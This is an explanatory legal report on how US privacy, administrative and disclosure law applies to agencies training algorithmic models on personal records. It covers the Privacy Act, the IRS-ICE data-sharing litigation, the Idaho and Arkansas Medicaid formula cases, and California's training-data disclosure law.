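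The 1977 commission proposed a stricter rule, which Congress never adopted, that would also have required a disclosure to match what people reasonably expected when they handed over the information. Under that rule, a claimant who filled in a form in 2015 could have argued that nobody applying for benefits expected their information to be used to train a fraud model.

### Accuracy and relevance

An agency may keep information about a person only if it is "relevant and necessary" to a purpose that a statute or executive order requires the agency to accomplish. A president can therefore create such a purpose without Congress. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to share and consolidate unclassified records to find waste, fraud and abuse. Two months later the agriculture department cited that order when it demanded that states hand over food-aid applicants' names, birth dates, addresses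 and Social Security numbers. The benefits office could cite the same order for its fraud model.

Relevance is an odd test for training data. A caseworker can say in advance that a claimant's income matters and their eye colour does not, but a developer often finds out which fields help predict fraud only by training a model with them. The developer can therefore defend almost any field as worth trying.

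The Act's accuracy duty requires an agency to keep records accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair to people when it makes decisions about them. This offers less protection when records are used to train a model, because an error in one person's record can harm someone else. If an old file wrongly says "fraud", the model learns from the mistake, but the office may never make another decision about that claimant. The people it does make decisions about are new claimants, whose own files may be entirely correct. A new claimant could argue that the risk score is itself an inaccurate record, but it is hard to show that a 4% risk is wrong for one person, who either committed fraud or did not.

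### Impact assessments and computer matching

The E-Government Act of 2002 fits training better than the Privacy Act does, because it applies whether or not anyone retrieves records by name. It requires an agency to conduct a privacy impact assessment before it develops or buys information technology that handles identifiable personal information, or starts a new collection of such information. The agency must state what it will collect and why, how it intends to use the information, with whom it will share it, what opportunity people have to consent, and how it will keep the data secure. The weak point is that an agency can list the intended use as "fraud detection" without mentioning that it will train a model.

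Agencies often start the assessments too late. In a 2022 GAO survey that Congresswoman Trahan's office cites, only a quarter of agencies said they "always" began early enough to influence a system's design. Half said their privacy staff were "sometimes" able to hold system managers accountable for completing the assessments. The office also quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation's complaint that the FBI ran a new biometric database for years under notices and assessments written for very different systems. After a late assessment of an ordinary database, the agency can still restrict access or delete a field, but if a model has already trained on that field, the agency must also retrain the model.

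People outside government have struggled to enforce this duty. The Electronic Privacy Information Center sued over unfinished assessments for a planned citizenship question on the census, but in 2019 the D.C. Circuit ordered the case dismissed because the group could not show that its members had suffered an injury.

GAO's *The Federal Government Has Increased Its AI Use* (2026) reports that OMB's guidance does not explain how agencies should assess the privacy risks of an AI system or identify best practices for addressing them. Experts whom GAO convened named the reuse of data for new purposes among the main risks, along with AI's ability to combine datasets and reveal information about people who were once anonymous.

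In 1988 Congress added separate rules to the Privacy Act for computer matching. They apply when an agency compares its records by computer with another set to check eligibility for benefits, recover debts or manage federal staff. The agencies must sign a written agreement, notify Congress, publish a notice and give people a chance to contest the results.

Suppose the benefits office joins its case files to another agency's wage records to train its model on how undeclared earnings relate to fraud. The join is a computerised comparison, but the office could argue that it is building a model, not checking anyone's eligibility. It might also cite the exclusion for matches that produce "aggregate statistical data without any personal identifiers". The model's weights arguably fit that description, but the joined table used to compute them has a row for every claimant. If the office then scores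 new claims by matching them against wage records, it has a much weaker case for avoiding the matching rules.

### Who may sue, and for what

| What the agency did | What a court can order | What that does about training |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to correct a record | Correction, once the person has gone through the agency's own process | Fixes the file and leaves the model alone |
| Refused to show someone their record | Access | Reveals the file and any stored score |
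| Made an adverse decision because a record was inaccurate | Damages | Helps only if the faulty record was the claimant's own |
| Broke another rule in the Act, with an adverse effect on someone | Damages | Covers an unlawful disclosure to a contractor, but cannot stop the training |

Damages are difficult to win. The agency must have acted intentionally or wilfully, and the Supreme Court decided in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) that only financial loss counts, which excludes distress and embarrassment. Someone whose file was used to train a model has usually lost no money. The time limit for suing is two years, and an agency may have used a model for longer than that before anyone outside the agency learns of it. The Act also makes it a crime to disclose records wilfully or to keep a system of records without a notice, but the maximum fine is $5,000 and only prosecutors can bring a case.

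To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a personal stake in the case. Under *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the plaintiff must have suffered a concrete harm that closely resembles one for which American courts have traditionally allowed people to sue. A violation of a privacy statute is not enough on its own.

### The disputes over DOGE

In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting initiative that Elon Musk ran for a time, prompted disputes over these rules. President Trump created it through an order that required agencies to give it full and prompt access to their unclassified records. Unions and privacy groups sued over its access to systems at the Treasury, the Education Department, the Social Security Administration and the government's personnel office.

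To show standing, the plaintiffs compared their harm to intrusion upon seclusion, the common-law wrong of prying into someone's private affairs. Several district judges accepted the comparison, but the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Maryland and neighbouring states, doubted it in *American Federation of Teachers v. Bessent*. It reasoned that this wrong protects people's peace and quiet and does not cover the disclosure of sensitive information as such. It lifted an order that had kept DOGE out of several agencies' systems. People objecting to training would find the comparison even harder to make, because a computer can fit a model to 10,000 files without anyone reading one.

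Some of DOGE's access to personal records led to disclosures. A DOGE team member at the Treasury emailed a spreadsheet of personal information to two officials at another agency without permission. In January 2026 the Justice Department revealed that two DOGE members working at the Social Security Administration had secretly communicated with a group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. One had signed an agreement that may have involved matching Social Security data to voter rolls. Congresswoman Trahan's office also mentions experts' fears that the data would be used to train commercial AI models, but gives no evidence that this happened.

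### How outsiders enforced a confidentiality law

The most successful challenge so far to the reuse of federal records, *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), relied on the tax code and concerned sharing records between agencies rather than training a model on them. In February 2025 ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, asked the IRS for information on about 700,000 people with deportation orders, and the IRS refused. In April the two agencies signed a memorandum based on the exception for criminal investigations in section 6103, the tax code's confidentiality rule. In June ICE asked for data on its "full alien population" of more than 7 million. An ICE official said the main aim was "to enrich" the agency's data, and the IRS refused again.

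Within a week, ICE returned to request the addresses of 1.28 million people. Treasury officials told the IRS to get legal approval from someone other than the official handling the matter, and the new official approved the request the same day. On 7 August the IRS sent ICE about 47,000 addresses. The exception allows disclosure only to officers "personally and directly engaged" in an investigation, but ICE had named a single employee for more than a million of the addresses it requested.

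The Center for Taxpayer Rights, a nonprofit, had already sued with a small-business association and two unions. They used the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) to try to stop the IRS from violating Section 6103. The APA lets a court set aside a "final agency action" that is arbitrary or contrary to law if no other adequate remedy exists. The plaintiffs had also alleged violations of the Privacy Act, but they left those out when they asked for an immediate halt.

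The Center could show that it had been harmed itself. Its events had fallen to a tenth of the previous year's number, and its cases for immigrants who file with a taxpayer number instead of a Social Security number had dropped from 14 to one. Extra outreach made up nearly 10% of its legal clinic's operating expenses. On 21 November 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly stayed the address-sharing policy, finding that the IRS had probably broken section 6103. She also found that the IRS had probably acted arbitrarily, because it never acknowledged or explained the change or considered the taxpayers who had relied on its promise of confidentiality. A court in Massachusetts issued a separate injunction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*.

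In February 2026 the IRS admitted that, for fewer than 5% of the 47,289 people it had matched, it had mistakenly given ICE extra address information where ICE's own was incomplete, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error* (2026). The judge thought the admission showed far more violations, about 42,000 by the count in Farrell's *IRS Broke Law 42K Times By Giving Info To ICE, Judge Says* (2026). The law required ICE to supply each taxpayer's address, but the judge wrote that the IRS would have accepted an entry like "Don't Care 12345", as quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*.

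In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, decided that same February, the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to block the memorandum between the two agencies because it was a nonbinding policy statement and therefore not a final action. When the government's lawyer cited that decision in the Center's case, Judge Patricia Millett pointed to the IRS's sworn account of how it had handled the requests. "Don't tell us this policy doesn't exist," she said, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*.

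On 8 September 2026 the appeals court upheld the block. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* quotes the court as writing that the IRS's procedure "indisputably contravenes the requirements" of the tax code. According to Law&Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns with ICE*, the procedure checked only that the address field contained five or nine digits, which did not have to be a real postcode. Public Citizen, the group behind the *Centro* case, says the procedure also let ICE leave out the responsible investigator and the relevance of the information.

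### Whether that route would work against training

The best guide for training inside one agency is *Alliance for Retired Americans v. Bessent* (2026), a DOGE case decided by the same judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The plaintiffs had standing but lost because the DOGE members given access to payment records were Treasury employees at the time. The judge reasoned that sharing records with an agency's own staff should have "few, if any, direct practical or legal consequences" for individuals and is probably not a final action. A policy of sending records outside the agency probably would be a final action, since the agency cannot get them back by itself.

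The decision does not discuss training, but a model that the benefits office builds with its own staff looks internal. A challenger could argue that training is also hard to undo, because deleting the files afterwards leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but the office can retrain or delete its own model at any time, whereas the IRS could not remove data from ICE's computers. It would probably be easier to wait and challenge the decision to use the finished model, as Medicaid recipients in Idaho and Arkansas challenged the formulas that set their care.

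If the office sends the files to a company or another agency for training, a court is more likely to find a final action. The challenger must still show which law the agency broke. Section 6103 of the tax code sets conditions that a judge can check one by one, and it protects noncitizens' returns as well as citizens'. The IRS trains its audit models on tax returns, and an outside agency that wanted returns to train a model would have to meet those conditions. For most other records, the challenger has only the Privacy Act and its loose compatibility test. The Fourth Circuit has suggested that the Act's list of remedies may rule out suits under the APA, although the Supreme Court mentioned such suits in *Cooper* as a possible way to get an injunction.

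Secrecy also makes it harder to sue. The Center had standing because news of the sharing frightened its clients away. If an agency trains a model in secret, no legal clinic loses clients over it, so the organisations best placed to sue have no harm to show.

### Proposals to rewrite the Act

Congresswoman Trahan's office wants Congress to stop regulating systems of records and instead regulate each purpose for which an agency handles personal information, with stricter rules for riskier purposes. Only Congress could authorise a purpose. The proposal would remove the need-to-know and routine-use exceptions, and officials would apply for access to the data for a particular purpose. A searchable public inventory would replace today's notices, matching agreements and impact assessments. Before an agency began handling data for a purpose, the inventory would list the legal authority, the data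 and the recipients. People could also log in to see their own records. The proposal is based on Estonia's system, which publishes the fields in every public database and the law that authorises them.

This would close the gap for training sets without names, as long as someone could still link the rows to people. But it may not reveal that the data is used for training. If "preventing benefit fraud" counts as one purpose, the benefits office could list the same data under the same law whether its staff check claims by hand or train a model. The inventory would need a separate entry for training, which the proposal does not include.

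An obvious objection is that Congress is slow. Agencies have relied on routine uses for sensible things, such as sharing data quickly after a security breach. Trahan's office would write the best of these into the statute, but an agency with a new need would have to wait for legislation. If Congress avoided the delay by authorising very broad purposes, the inventory would be as vague as the notices it replaced. The scheme would also be expensive to run, and the office itself warns that "an unfunded mandate is an unimplementable mandate."

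The office wants courts to award compensation for emotional and reputational harm and to issue injunctions under the Act itself. Senator Ron Wyden's 2025 bill would allow damages for non-financial harm and add punitive damages. Neither proposal would settle who has standing after *TransUnion*, because the Supreme Court based that decision on the Constitution.

### Orders to delete a model

The boldest remedy on the list is the model deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, which requires an offender to destroy a model whose training data it used unlawfully. The Federal Trade Commission has imposed such orders on companies. In 2021, for example, it made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures. Trahan's office proposes letting courts issue these orders against federal agencies.

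Without such an order, an agency that breaks the law can delete the files and keep the model it trained on them. Trahan's proposal has only one caveat, that courts should balance such orders against agencies' need to deliver programmes and services. People who depend on benefits may suffer if an agency suddenly loses a model that helps process their claims, but a judge could allow time to build a replacement. The benefits office could quickly refit its simple fraud model, and an office with a fine-tuned language model could go back to the version it bought.

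A more serious difficulty is that destroying a model can be disproportionate. If one claimant's file entered the training set unlawfully, removing it would barely change the scores, and destroying the whole model would achieve little more than retraining it without that file. Destruction makes more sense when an agency had no right to most of the data. It can also hurt the people it is supposed to help, because a claimant appealing a decision may need the model to show how it produced the score. A court would therefore have to keep a sealed copy.

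Deletion also doesn't improve the next model. If the office obtained the same 10,000 files lawfully and retrained on them, the skewed labels would produce the same weights.

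## Medicaid formulas struck down in Idaho and Arkansas

Disabled adults in Idaho won a federal case against a state benefits formula, partly because the court examined the records behind it and found them so poor. In Arkansas, people in a similar programme defeated an algorithm without examining any data, because the state had not properly told the public that it would use one. Both programmes are part of Medicaid, the health insurance that US states run under federal rules for people with low incomes or disabilities. They pay for help at home so that people can stay out of institutions.

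### How Idaho turned needs into dollars

Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare sets a yearly budget for each of about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. *Memorandum Decision and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) describes the method. An assessor meets the person, usually with a guardian or relative, and fills in a six-page form about needs such as feeding, dressing and nursing. For toileting, the assessor chooses between "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support". Software then converts each answer into a dollar amount.

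The software starts with a fixed sum, the "constant", and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. One plaintiff, K.C., had a constant of $24,476.75 for 2011–12. The software took off $3,190.68 for K.C.'s age and added $8,881.87 for the living situation, which gives

$$24{,}476.75 - 3{,}190.68 + 8{,}881.87 = 30{,}167.94$$

before the other adjustments. This is the same kind of sum as the one inside the benefits office's fraud model, with dollar amounts for weights. The department built the tool from 2009 and 2010 records, which combined assessments of people's needs with what Medicaid had paid for their care.

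Past payments are an imperfect guide to need, as investigators' findings are to fraud. In payment data, a person who went without help in 2009 because no carer was available would look like someone who needed little.

### How the plaintiffs got the formula

In July 2011 the department sent notices of lower budgets. The plaintiffs alleged in their class complaint, published by the ACLU of Idaho (2019), that the department had cut budgets by as much as 42% without explanation and that it described its methods as "secrets".

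The court blocked the cuts, and the two sides then agreed to an injunction that restored the old budgets and required the department to let plaintiffs copy specified documents it had used to calculate budgets. In *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*, Judge B. Lynn Winmill later allowed 16 people to bring a class action on behalf of everyone in the programme. The Ninth Circuit upheld the original injunction in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (Smith and Clifton, 2015). Meanwhile, the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned the department's principal research analyst, Derrick Snow, under oath about how it had built the formula, and hired an expert to study it.

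A partial settlement then made access permanent. It lets participants and applicants inspect and copy information and data about the department's past, present and future budget methods, and lets the general public inspect and copy the methods, models and tools. Winmill's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) allows redactions only to protect people's identities or a lawful privilege, and rules out two exemptions in Idaho's public records law. Idaho agreed to open up the data and the formula, while the IRS is still fighting over descriptions of its training data.

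### Four records in five went unused

The department started with 3,512 records. It threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. In 643 of the others, the Medicaid number matched nothing in the department's systems. More were incomplete or unbelievable, including one that gave a participant a budget of $24 million, and 243 had obviously incomplete totals for the care Medicaid had paid for. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733 of them. The department did not find out at the time why the other 265 had failed. A later analysis showed they lacked crucial answers from the needs assessment.

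The court put the unused share at 66%, which is about right if one starts counting after the first 1,300 had gone. Measured against all 3,512 records, it is

$$1 - \frac{733}{3512} \approx 79\%$$

The department argued that 733 records were still enough for a statistically significant result. That addresses random error, which shrinks as a sample grows, but the more serious concern is which records were missing. Snow found that the region around Caldwell had substantially fewer records than its size warranted, and attributed this to a change in how the region kept its database.

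Suppose a region has 20% of the participants, and their care costs an average of $40,000 a year, compared with $30,000 elsewhere. The true average is $32,000. If the region supplies only 5% of the records, the average in the data is $30,500, and collecting a million more records in the same proportions would not change it. Nobody knows whether Idaho's formula had this error, because the department never checked how many people received too little.

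Judge Winmill inferred from the known errors that the data probably contained many unknown ones, and that the department lacked quality control. The first inference is questionable, since careful cleaning also turns up many bad records. The second is easier to defend, because a careful department would have wanted to know what was wrong with the last 265 records.

### From bad data to a constitutional violation

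The US Constitution bars states from taking people's property without due process of law. The Ninth Circuit had already held that participants had a property interest in their benefits, so the department could not cut them without fair procedures. Judges decide which procedures are fair using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

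The poor records were evidence of the risk of a wrong decision, and the department's own staff supplied more. A programme manager estimated that about 15% of participants might need more than the formula gave them, and Snow put the figure at up to 10%. These estimates amount to between 360 and 540 people. The department replied that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but hundreds of people could still have too little even if the average participant had enough. The department also knew that it should recalculate the formula every year and had not done so. The programme manager said that the department had always meant to test the formula regularly, but had stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit began.

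Until the state abolished the procedure, participants could ask for a person to review the budget set by the formula, and 62% of reviewed budgets went up. People mostly ask for a review when they think their budget is too low, so this suggests they were often right, but it is not an error rate for the whole programme.

The appeals that remained were hard to win. Hearing officers had no power to change a budget. Programme managers could raise one only if "health and safety" required it, a phrase nobody had defined in writing, and they did not give reasons when they refused. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator to help them. At a hearing, participants could not use the booklet containing their own assessment scores, even though a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The booklet's publisher feared that it would lose sales and that people would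 learn to give the right answers. The judge thought a protective order, and access to only the necessary pages, would address most of those concerns.

The judge held that the formula's unreliability "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights". The discarded records were only part of the reason. The judge might have upheld a formula fitted to equally messy data if the department had tested it every year and let people correct its mistakes.

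### The remedy, and how long it took

The judge did not write a new formula, because the two sides' experts disagreed about how to fix the old one. Saying that the court was "not requiring perfection", the judge instead gave the department 90 days to file four plans: to improve the formula and test it regularly, to define "health and safety", to find every participant a suitable representative for an appeal, and to let people use the relevant parts of the assessment booklet.

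According to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the class settlement that the court approved in 2016 required an entirely new system, with input from participants, their families and the ACLU. In 2024, thirteen years after the first notices, the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who works with the parties, to speed up the process. The ACLU, which represents the plaintiffs, says that Idaho still has not put a fair system in place.

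The injunction protected existing budgets during the delay, which limited the harm to participants. But few people could bring such a challenge alone. By March 2016 the plaintiffs' lawyers had earned $400,234 in fees, which the judge ordered the state to pay.

The participants could sue because they had lost money, whether or not their own files were among the 733. A person whose 2009 record was used to train the formula, but who had since left the programme, would have had no such claim.

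### Arkansas and the missing notice

In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' assessments to decide how many hours of help with tasks such as dressing and bathing each person in its ARChoices programme would get. The programme served about 8,800 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge: End care-hours setup* (2018). The plaintiffs, who had severe physical disabilities and low incomes, alleged that the switch cut their hours by 43% on average, as summarised in Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*.

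Arkansas's algorithm used Resource Utilization Groups, a classification that outside researchers had developed to sort people by their assessed needs. The state had not trained the algorithm on its own residents' records, so it had no training set of its own to disclose. Anyone objecting to the data would have had to question whether a system developed elsewhere suited people in Arkansas.

The Arkansas plaintiffs won on procedural grounds. Arkansas law, like federal law, requires an agency to announce a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it. In 2017 the state supreme court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the Department of Human Services had failed to give adequate public notice, and he barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule.

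Later that week, legislators approved an emergency rule that let the department carry on, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen held the department in contempt for "willful defiance". The state supreme court overturned that finding five to two because it considered the emergency rule compliant with the order, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The department then issued a new rule. A lower court found that the department had followed the correct procedure this time and lifted the injunction, so the supreme court dismissed the department's appeal as moot in April 2019, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

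Arkansas had skipped the notice that would have let people object before the cuts. But to get the injunction lifted, the department had to show only that it had followed the procedure, and nobody had to prove that the hours of care were enough.

### Where the two routes meet

The Arkansas route is easier for challengers, who need only show that the agency adopted what amounts to a rule and skipped a required procedural step. The agency can then correct the procedure and keep the algorithm. The Idaho route requires access to the data, an expert and years of work, but if the challengers win, the agency has to fix the formula itself.

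In *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit held that a federal agency may not base a rule on critical data that only the agency has seen. If a model counts as a rule, the agency might have to publish the training data, or a version with identities removed, so that people can comment on it. The agency must answer significant comments, and under the APA a court can set the rule aside as arbitrary if the agency ignored an important problem. Losing four-fifths of the records could well be such a problem. Some judges doubt that the APA requires this much disclosure. Brett Kavanaugh, then on the D.C. Circuit, wrote in 2008 that the *Portland Cement* doctrine had no basis in the APA's text.

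### When a model escapes notice and comment

All of this applies only if the model counts as a rule that needs notice and comment, and the APA has broad exceptions. It exempts interpretive rules, which explain what existing law means, along with general policy statements and rules about an agency's internal organisation and procedure. It also exempts matters relating to agency management, grants, benefits and contracts.

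An agency could argue that its model is interpretive because it only applies existing standards. That argument would have been unconvincing in Idaho, because nobody could have worked out from the statute how many dollars "total support" with toileting was worth.

The exception for internal procedure is a bigger obstacle. In *American Hospital Association v. Bowen* (1987), the D.C. Circuit considered instructions telling contractors which cases to review under Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people. It held that the government could issue the instructions without notice and comment because they changed which cases reviewers examined, not the standard for payment. A new standard, or a presumption against certain operations, would have required notice and comment. By that reasoning, the benefits office could probably skip notice and comment for a model that only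 picks claims to investigate, but a model that sets the payment is much closer to a rule.

The exception for benefits also varies by programme. The federal health department waived the exception in 1971 and reclaimed it in 2025. However, Medicare has its own statute, which the Supreme Court held in *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019) requires notice and comment even for some policies that the APA would exempt. Other programmes have similar provisions. In 2026 a federal court set aside the housing department's entire annual notice of homelessness grants because a specific statute required public comment first, according to the Legal Aid Foundation of Los Angeles' *Notice of Ruling* (2026).

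These distinctions matter for Medicare, which in January 2026 began a six-state trial, WISeR, in which private companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments. A FOIA lawsuit filed that March seeks records about AI review of Medicare claims. The records could help show whether the software only selects cases for a clinician to review or makes certain treatments harder to get. *Bowen* would probably protect the first use, but the second might be a new standard that required public comment. The suit can produce only documents, but the Idaho plaintiffs also needed the department's documents before they could challenge its data.

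Even when a model counts as a rule, a plaintiff under the APA must point to a final action and a concrete harm, as in the disputes over tax data and DOGE. Idaho's notices met both requirements because they stated how much money each person would lose. But a claimant flagged by the fraud model for investigation has not yet lost any benefit and may never learn why the investigator called.

### FEMA's unpublished instructions

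FOIA lets people request documents, and it also requires agencies to post online any staff manuals and instructions that affect the public. It limits agencies' power to rely on unpublished ones against people. La Unión del Pueblo Entero, a south Texas organisation with more than 8,000 member families, is invoking the duty to publish against the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which pays for home repairs after disasters.

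La Unión del Pueblo Entero's *Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief* (2021) alleges that inspectors, who need no construction experience, record damage on a device that FEMA has programmed with unpublished policies. A computer system then uses their data to send each applicant a decision. One standard letter tells people that they are ineligible because their home is safe to live in, but not whether the inspector saw no damage, blamed the damage on something other than the disaster, or thought it too minor. After some disasters, the group says, FEMA rejected every appeal about roofs without warning anyone that such appeals were pointless.

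Earlier challenges had failed. After Hurricane Dolly, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that FEMA's published standards were specific enough, Courthouse News reported. In a second suit, described in Public Citizen's *Barbosa v. Department of Homeland Security*, homeowners used the APA to challenge FEMA's decisions on their own applications. Courts dismissed it because the disaster-relief statute bars suits over FEMA's discretionary decisions.

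La Unión del Pueblo Entero asked only for publication, which avoids that problem. In August 2023 a district judge agreed that FEMA had not shown that it had searched properly for the records, and that courts can make orders about future records under FOIA. The judge left open whether a court can enforce the duty to post them online, according to *Court opinion issued Aug. 1, 2023* (Blutstein, 2023). The district court later ruled for FEMA. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit reversed in part and sent the case back, according to the Department of Justice, so at least part of the group's claim is still pending.

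The complaint concerns instructions that people wrote, and it is less clear how the duty would apply to a trained model. A manual that tells staff to investigate every claim scoring above 70 is plainly an instruction to staff. No official reads the weights that produce the score, although they may leave staff with less discretion than any manual would. A challenger could argue that an agency should not escape the duty by moving its instructions from a manual into a model's weights. For enforcement models, the agency would invoke FOIA's exemption for law-enforcement techniques.

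### Whether retraining makes a new rule

An agency must normally amend a rule through the same procedure it used to adopt the rule. This complicates the regular testing and improvement that the Idaho judge demanded, because the dollar amounts change each time the department refits its formula.

The D.C. Circuit dealt with a similar problem in *Batterton v. Marshall* (1980). It held that the Labor Department should have taken public comments before changing how it calculated the unemployment rates that determined each area's share of job-training money. But the department did not need to take comments every time the rates themselves changed. An agency could similarly adopt a model's training method as the rule and treat new weights as the method's output.

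Suppose Idaho's rule required the department to refit the same formula every year to the previous two years' records. If the allowance for toileting then fell by $600, the department could reasonably say it was applying the rule. Adding a new variable or leaving out records from one region would change the method. Large cuts could still take effect without public comment, since the same method can give very different results on new data. A threshold would help, perhaps one that required a new round of public comment if any allowance changed by more than 5%.

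### How much existing law can do

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron argued that programmers often make new policy when they translate rules into code, without public comment and sometimes without their own agency noticing. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Citron wanted agencies to open these systems to outside scrutiny, test them and give people a real explanation of each decision. The Arkansas case supports her point about public comment, and the Idaho case supports her call for testing.

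Cary Coglianese and David Lehr were more optimistic in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), arguing that machine learning fits fairly comfortably within existing law. The *Mathews* test depends heavily on a procedure's error rate, so an accurate model could satisfy it better than an error-prone official. They also argued that an agency could explain a model adequately by disclosing its aim, data and test results, but not every parameter. The Idaho ruling is compatible with this view, because the judge did not object to formulas as such. But the department would have failed even this fairly lenient standard, since it had hardly any test results to disclose.

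David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho doubt that courts will review most of the important models. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020), they point out that judges usually let agencies decide whom to investigate, and that notice-and-comment rulemaking works poorly for models that keep changing. They propose that agencies have people decide a random sample of cases without the model, then compare the results.

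This would have been quite cheap in Idaho. If reviewers had examined 200 of the 3,600 budgets at random and found 24 too low, they would have estimated that 12% of all budgets were too low, with a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{200}} \approx 0.045$$

or about 4.5 percentage points either way. The 62% of budgets that rose on reconsideration could not supply such an estimate, because they came from people who had asked for a review. A random sample would also have included participants who had no guardian and would never have appealed.

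## California's training-data law, which covers public agencies

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), enacted in September 2024 and in effect since January 2026, requires any public agency that offers people a generative AI tool to post a summary of the tool's training data online. Agencies must do this even if no one requests it, whereas Idaho disclosed its budget formula only after disabled residents sued. The law also applies to companies, and one of them, Elon Musk's xAI, is challenging it in court.

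### Who must publish, and when

*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), collected in AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes in its definition of a developer any business, individual or "state or local government agency" that builds an AI system for the public to use or substantially changes one. The definition does not mention federal agencies, so an agency such as the IRS need not publish anything under the law.

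An agency can become a developer by substantially modifying a model that someone else built. A "substantial modification" is any new version or update that materially changes what a system does or how well it does it, including the results of retraining or fine-tuning. Suppose the benefits office buys a language model, fine-tunes it on old decision letters and puts it on its website to answer claimants' questions. The office must post its summary before the chatbot goes live, and again before it releases any materially different version. The law does not define "materially", so the office makes the first judgement about whether its own update qualifies.

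The law also applies to systems and modifications released since 1 January 2022, whose developers had until 1 January 2026 to post their training-data documentation. It covers free tools, and it covers test data because it defines training to include testing and validation.

The State of California's *GenAI Policy*, in the state's administrative manual, also requires state entities to post documentation about the data behind generative systems they have developed. For cities and counties, the duty comes only from the statute.

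### San José's translator and the twelve items

San José residents use the city's 311 service to report problems such as potholes and abandoned cars. In 2020 the city added Spanish and Vietnamese. The first translation tool it tried was so poor that five out of seven Vietnamese speakers preferred simplified English, according to the City of San José's *San José Non-English Access and Engagement*. The city therefore further trained Google's translation model on pairs of matching phrases in two languages. It chose phrases that reflected how local people speak, including a southern Vietnamese dialect from before 1975.

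Translation software produces text patterned on its training text, so it seems to fit the law's definition of generative AI, although the city could argue that legislators were thinking of chatbots. The tool's age raises a bigger question, because it predates the 2022 cut-off and the duty applies only if the city has since released a materially better version. The city may well have done so, because it describes adding data to improve the model, but it gives no dates for any retraining.

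The table compares the law's twelve items with what the City of San José has published in that account and in its *Vendor FactSheet for Algorithmic Systems*, which went online before the law took effect.

| What a summary must cover | What San José has published |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | City-provided phrases, added to Google's own data |
| 2. How the data serve the system's purpose | They teach it 311 vocabulary and local dialects |
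| 3. Number of data points, in ranges if preferred | 1,178 Spanish and 2,049 Vietnamese pairs |
| 4. Types of data points, or of labels | Sentence pairs |
| 5. Whether any data has copyright, trademark or patent protection, or all of it is in the public domain | Nothing |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Nothing |
| 7. Whether the data include personal information | Nothing |
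| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information | Nothing |
| 9. Any cleaning or other processing, and why | A translator helped retrain the model where its translations failed review |
| 10. When the developer collected the data, and whether it still does | Nothing |
| 11. When the developer first used the data | Only that translation began in 2020 |
| 12. Whether development used synthetic data | Nothing |

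The city could supply the missing information in a few sentences. It might state, for instance, that it owns the phrases, that staff collected them in 2019 and 2020, and that none are synthetic. It would also have to cover the 100 sentences that twenty people rated while testing the tool.

The seventh item, on whether the training data include personal information, might be awkward for San Jose. Cities Today's *Why San Jose is betting on AI* reports that the city compiled its Vietnamese training set from public queries. Someone reporting an abandoned car may well give a name, an address or a number plate. The truthful answer is yes unless staff removed such details, in which case they would have to mention the removal under the ninth item.

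### What a compliant page could leave out

An answer of "yes" would satisfy the law, however. A resident who had once sent a message in Vietnamese to report a car could not tell from that answer whether the training set contained their message or what the message revealed about them. The law gives them no right to ask or to have the message removed.

Under the law, the page could also omit how well the tool works, but San José's factsheet includes scores on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches a human one. The tool scored 34 from Vietnamese into English and 67 from Spanish into English. Google discourages comparing scores across languages, but the city's reviewers also judged the Vietnamese-to-English translation relatively poor. That direction matters a good deal because staff read residents' requests in English.

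No one could have predicted this from the size of the datasets, since the city used more Vietnamese pairs than Spanish ones. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as drafted, arguing that knowing what a model trained on does not show whether it will perform well in a particular use. San José's tool supports that argument, but it is a better reason to publish test results too than to publish less about training data.

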